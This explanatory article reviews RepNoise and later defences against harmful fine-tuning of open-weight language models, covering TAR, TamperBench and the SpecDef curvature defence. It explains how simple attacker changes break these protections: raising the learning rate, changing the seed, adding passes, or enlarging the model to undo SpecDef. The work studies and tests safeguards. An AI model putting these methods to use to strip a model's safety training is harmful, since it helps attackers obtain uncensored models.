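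Two further tests suggest the same. Training on 52,002 ordinary instructions raised the undefended model's harmfulness from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale, and the defended model's from 1.16 to 2.13. Training on 10 examples of an absolutely obedient assistant raised the scores to 4.2 and 3.4 respectively. The authors conclude that RepNoise defends against both, but the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one in the first test and only modestly better in the second.

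### Does the defence go deep?

The authors believe that RepNoise works because it removes harmful information throughout the model. To test this, they froze some of the model's 32 layers while applying the defence, then attacked the model with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate. The protection vanished when the earliest layers were frozen, and the score was 0.73. The score was 0.55 when the middle layers were frozen and 0.13 when layers 20 to 31 were frozen. Each group contains about a third of the layers, so the number of frozen weights does not explain the difference.

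One result does not fit the pattern. Freezing only the last layer gave 0.67, although freezing it together with the eleven layers before it did almost no damage. This may be due to chance variation between runs. Two other measurements support the claim about depth. Adversarial loss changed the weights and lowered the probability of harmful text mostly in the last layers, while RepNoise spread both effects more evenly.

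The evidence that information disappears is weaker. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. The probes did significantly worse on an earlier RepNoise model with β = 4 than on the original model. On the main model, with β = 0.001, their average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. Yet the main model resisted attack much better, scoring 0.12 in the strongest of the main attacks, compared with 0.65 for the β = 4 model (lower is better). The model that lost more information was therefore easier to retrain, which fits poorly with the researchers' explanation.

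The probes may be measuring the wrong thing, however. A model has to recognize that a question is harmful to refuse it, and that is different from knowing the answer. The probes do give some support to the original premise. Harmful fine-tuning did not make them more accurate, which suggests that the attack uses information the model already has.

### Stronger attacks and fragile settings

One of the authors' slides carries the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0003, the harmfulness score reached 0.74, the same as for an undefended model. A second pass through the data also defeated the defence at a learning rate of 0.00008. Neither attack takes special skill, because the attacker only has to change one number or wait perhaps half an hour longer. In the immunization paper's terms, RepNoise provides weak resistance, and only against an attacker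 with a very small budget.

The defence also depends on the right settings. Doubling the learning rate used to apply it raised the score under the strongest main attack from 0.12 to 0.74. The score was 0.78 with two passes instead of one, and 0.73 with 1,000 pairs instead of 10,000. Wehner and colleagues likewise report that small changes in settings often cause large drops in performance across representation engineering.

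Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in a training run, affects how well the defence works. The researchers used 42, a common default, for their main results. With seeds 7 and 17, the defence failed against the strongest attack, with scores of 0.75 and 0.77. Another appendix reports much better results for seed 17, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Because they had searched for good settings using seed 42, the main table probably shows the method at close to its best. A developer could try several seeds and release the most resistant model, but would need to attack each one thoroughly to identify it.

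### Unfamiliar kinds of harm

RepNoise generalized well within BeaverTails. The researchers withheld five categories from the defence, including violent and privacy-related questions, then attacked models with 1,000 examples from each. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model scored 0.74 to 0.80, while the defended model scored 0.00 to 0.14.

The defence did badly outside the BeaverTails dataset. HEX-PHI is a similar collection of harmful questions, but with different sources and formatting and a few new categories, such as malware. Training on 100 HEX-PHI examples raised the defended model's score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples produced a score of only 0.06. A defence built on BeaverTails also failed against training on toxic text. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model became more toxic than the undefended one, scoring 0.63 against 0.40.

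When the researchers extended the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI examples, the score after the HEX-PHI attack fell to 0.01. RepNoise can therefore cover a new kind of harm if the developer has examples of it, but each harmful answer needs a matching safe one, which makes the data more expensive to collect. The model must also already have safety training. On the plain Llama 2 7B, which has none, the score after an attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate was 0.63 with the defence and 0.71 without.

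## Has the defence held up, and what did the group prove in 2026?

RepNoise has mostly done poorly in later tests, some of them by the Dalhousie group itself. It slows weak attacks, but ordinary changes to the attacker's settings still defeat it, and its results vary widely between runs. By 2026 the group had turned to the more general question of how much protection a developer can get by making harmful training slow.

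### Later tests of RepNoise

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues tested whether defended models could relearn hazardous biology. They trained each model on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and counted the training steps until the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly. Each run lasted at most 510 steps of six questions each. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

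| Model | Accuracy at start | Steps at rate 0.000001 | Steps at 0.000005 | Steps at 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 0.33 | not reached (0.47) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 0.29 | not reached (0.31) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise resisted the attack for the whole run. At the next rate, it delayed the attacker by 10 steps, or 60 questions, and part of that delay may reflect its lower starting accuracy. TAR, a rival method, lasted longer but failed at the same rates. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the researchers varied the learning rate.

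The group also repeated the kind of attack RepNoise was built for, using harmful answers from BeaverTails. At the lowest rate, only about 10% of the model's answers were harmful at the end of the run. At the four higher rates, the share passed 60% after 216, 143, 130 and 63 steps. Undefended Llama 3.1 8B took 96, 76, 63 and 40 steps, so the attack needed roughly twice as many steps against RepNoise at most rates. The comparison is rough because the RepNoise model may have started from a different version of Llama.

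Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Monash University in Australia, tested RepNoise on Llama 2 7B in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They fine-tuned the defended model on harmful examples alone, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and then asked it 699 harmful questions. Their harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. RepNoise scored 13.0 after 5 passes through the data, 15.7 after 20, 43.4 after 50 and 55.8 after 100. Doubling the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0001 had an even larger effect, raising the score from 9.6 to 54.5.

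RepNoise's good results depended partly on the random seed. When the Monash researchers repeated the 20-pass attack with three seeds, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9. At a learning rate of 0.00005, it scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2. Their own defence, BECON, varied by less than three points in both cases. They ran RepNoise with its published settings, and careful tuning might have improved its results. But the seed had also determined whether RepNoise worked in the original 2024 experiments, so the instability probably comes from the method.

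Nguyen and colleagues at Monash also built defence, attack and evaluation sets that did not overlap. In the BeaverTails subsets from the RepNoise paper, which other researchers had reused, the three sets shared some material. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues had pointed this out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, a paper from Virginia Tech, describes a similar weakness in four immunization methods. Their protection dropped substantially when the attacker's data, training method or starting weights changed. The main experiments used image generators and image classifiers, so they are not direct evidence about RepNoise in chatbots.

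### TAR and TamperBench

Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), about three months after the first version of the RepNoise paper. Unlike RepNoise, TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks with different learning rates, optimizers and batch sizes. Many of these attacks were not used in training, and the researchers added some of them after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions. This is close to what the immunization paper had recommended, yet TAR has not held up well either.

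In the broadest test so far, *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each attack on each model, they tested 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly each one met a harmful request. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That rule excludes the incoherent models that made some earlier harmfulness scores hard to interpret.

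All 21 models in TamperBench had a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers separately rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. RepNoise is in neither group, so TamperBench has no score for it.

TAR appears in both. The version its developers released lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. In the immunization paper's terms, it gained a little resistance by giving up stability. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt TAR, their version lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

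### Links with other researchers

RepNoise has been more successful as a reference point than as a defence. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on harmful fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, calls it "a well-known defense method". *GIFT* (2025) adapts its noise term to image generators. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), presents RepNoise as a shift from keeping outputs safe to removing usable information from inside the model. The survey also notes RepNoise's limitations and suggests that defences applied before release may share a weakness against attackers who adapt.

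The four conditions have also had some influence. Nguyen and colleagues follow the immunization paper in measuring resistance, performance on ordinary tasks and trainability.

Much of the criticism comes from people whose work the group uses. Qi and Wei's study of durability examined both TAR and RepNoise, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes. Rosati and colleagues adopted some of the study's improvements in their 2026 experiments, such as shuffling the data differently for each seed. They also rely on a survey of harmful fine-tuning by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, who developed Vaccine, one of the defences RepNoise competed with in 2024.

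Rosati also coauthored *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) with Zora Che, Stephen Casper and others. TamperBench, which Casper also coauthored, takes its definition of tampering from that paper.

The study of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, has a similar history. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several defences of image classifiers had seemed strong only because they obscured the gradient. The Dalhousie researchers cite this result as a reason not to rely on hiding the gradient from an attacker. Carlini later coauthored the durability study with Qi and Wei.

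### Curvature and the speed of training

The 2026 paper starts from optimization theory. Curvature is how quickly the slope, or gradient, of the loss changes as the weights move. If the loss curves sharply, even a modest step overshoots, so training has to take short ones. Let the curvature constant $L$ be the maximum curvature. For plain gradient descent, the best learning rate is $1/L$, and training diverges above $2/L$.

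To estimate how many steps this costs, Rosati and colleagues use a classic result by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. His accelerated method has the best guarantee possible for a method that uses only gradients. To bring the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the number of steps $k$ must satisfy

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

where $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$ is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants. Suppose that everything under the square root except $L$ comes to 10,000. With $L = 1$ the formula gives 99 steps, and with $L = 100$ it gives 999. A curvature constant 100 times as large therefore means about 10 times as many steps.

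According to the formula, a defender can slow an attacker by increasing either the distance or the curvature. The authors reject increasing the distance, because a pretrained model's weights are usually already close to those for a new task, and attempts to push them further away have not worked. They also reject trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss well above the lowest point. Such traps are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and some training methods can escape them.

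The bound assumes a smooth loss that is convex, or bowl-shaped, near the starting point. It also guarantees success only after a given number of steps, and a particular run may succeed sooner. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier curvature-based defences. They argue that the harmful loss should also be nearly flat around the released weights, so that each step gains the attacker little. In one of their tests, a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was school mathematics. Changing the curvature alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9 to 20.1, flattening alone lowered it to 10.4, and doing both lowered it to 3.7. But with two other kinds of ordinary data, changing the curvature alone worked nearly as well as doing both.

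### How SpecDef works

Measuring the curvature of a large model directly is impractical, because the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes it, has a row and a column for every weight. The group's main technical step was to show that a developer can raise the curvature through the weight matrices alone. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest, then

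$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c\,\sigma_1(B)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $B$ is one of the model's weight matrices. The factor $c$ combines the singular values of two other matrices, which depend on the data and the other layers, with a measure of how well all three matrices line up. Unless $c$ is zero, making $\sigma_1(B)$ larger forces the curvature up too.

Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, does this without changing the model's outputs. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$, and adds a new layer next to each matrix to shrink the same directions by the same factor. For example, suppose that part of a model multiplies its input by 3. SpecDef would replace this with a multiplication by 3,000 followed by one by 0.001. The result is the same until someone trains the model. A training step that adds 0.0001 would turn the original 3 into 3.0001, but adding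 0.0001 to the 0.001 gives $3{,}000 \times 0.0011 = 3.3$, a change 3,000 times as large.

An attacker can compensate by lowering the learning rate, but many language models learn nothing at rates below about 0.000001 because the updates are too small to have any effect. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every rate is either too high for stable training or too low to be useful. Applying SpecDef requires no training, and it took under 15 seconds for 10 layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model.

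### Results on language and image models

The researchers counted a defence as successful if the attack made the model unusable, since a criminal wants one that works. Their threshold was a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In the biology test, they applied SpecDef with $\alpha$ = 10,000 to a model that had already undergone unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge. The model broke down within about 10 steps at all five learning rates and with all three seeds. Its accuracy was around 0.2, about what guessing would achieve.

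Defending against harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails required a stronger setting. With $\alpha$ = 1,000,000, every run broke down and at most 4% of answers were rated harmful. Lower values were unreliable and could help the attacker. On gpt-oss-20b, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest rate took 580 steps without SpecDef but only 16 with $\alpha$ = 1,000. Some runs broke down at that setting, and all of them did at $\alpha$ = 10,000.

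The immunization paper had called for tests of attacks that take curvature into account, and here the group ran them with the optimizers Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon performed best, but it too failed in every run at $\alpha$ = 100,000.

The researchers tested SpecDef on images using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which other researchers had removed the ability to generate nudity. A detector found 59 instances of nudity in the model's test images. Retraining raised the count to 311 without a defence and to 128 with IMMA, an earlier defence for image models. With SpecDef at $\alpha$ = 10,000 on all 48 targeted matrices, the count was zero. Applying $\alpha$ = 100 to five random layers gave about 420 instances, more than with no defence.

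They also tested whether a model could relearn Van Gogh's style. At a learning rate of 0.0001, SpecDef did much better than IMMA, and in the strongest settings the retrained model produced only black images. At rates of 0.00001 and below, IMMA scored better than SpecDef with $\alpha$ = 10,000, so SpecDef's advantage again depended on a high enough multiplier.

Before any retraining, SpecDef had little effect on ordinary use. Even with $\alpha$ at one billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point. SpecDef's serious drawback is that it blocks all fine-tuning, including harmless fine-tuning. It therefore fails the trainability condition the group set out in 2024, which RepNoise largely met.

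### The limit theorem

The same paper proves that defences of this kind cannot stop a knowledgeable attacker. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the defended model's weight matrices. Rosati and colleagues show that an attacker can reduce it to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by training a model about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is one million, doubling the model's size brings it down to 1,000, and tripling the size brings it down to 100. The defender could square $M$ to a trillion, but the attacker would then need only six times the original size, instead of three, to reach 100. The attacker's cost grows in proportion to the number of digits in $M$, while the defender has to multiply $M$ itself.

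The proof assumes a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. It also assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts between the weight matrices cannot amplify a signal or its derivatives without limit. The authors prove that, under these conditions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so every defence that works by raising curvature is open to the same attack. They extend the result to common designs, including the transformers behind chatbots, under further technical assumptions.

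They also claim more broadly that the attack works against any method that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes. This claim depends on their argument against using distance or bad local minima, which they base on earlier research and do not prove. RepNoise does not fit the proof neatly either, since they suspect that it lowers curvature. They report that defences which flatten the loss are even easier to defeat. Nguyen and colleagues found that RepNoise, TAR and BECON all ended with harmful scores between 52 and 56 after 100 passes, which they see as a sign of a shared limit.

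In an experiment on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters, the attack required about the resources the theorem predicts. After the researchers had applied SpecDef to every layer, undoing it required making the model about 4 times as large for $\alpha$ = 100,000, 6 times for one million and 10 times for ten million. At ten million, the memory needed rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which a good gaming computer could handle. With the same tenfold increase, a defended model of 20 billion parameters would grow to about 200 billion, which few individuals could afford to train.

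### Accidents and determined attackers

The authors distinguish between safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and security, where somebody is. They think slowing training can help with safety. For example, it could keep a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service. For security, they conclude that slowing training deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons.

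The current version of SpecDef would prevent the accident only by also preventing the customer-service training. The authors suggest that later versions might block only certain kinds of data, but they have not built one. Unskilled attackers do not have to defeat the defence themselves, because one capable person could do it and post the result online, where thousands of uncensored models are already available.
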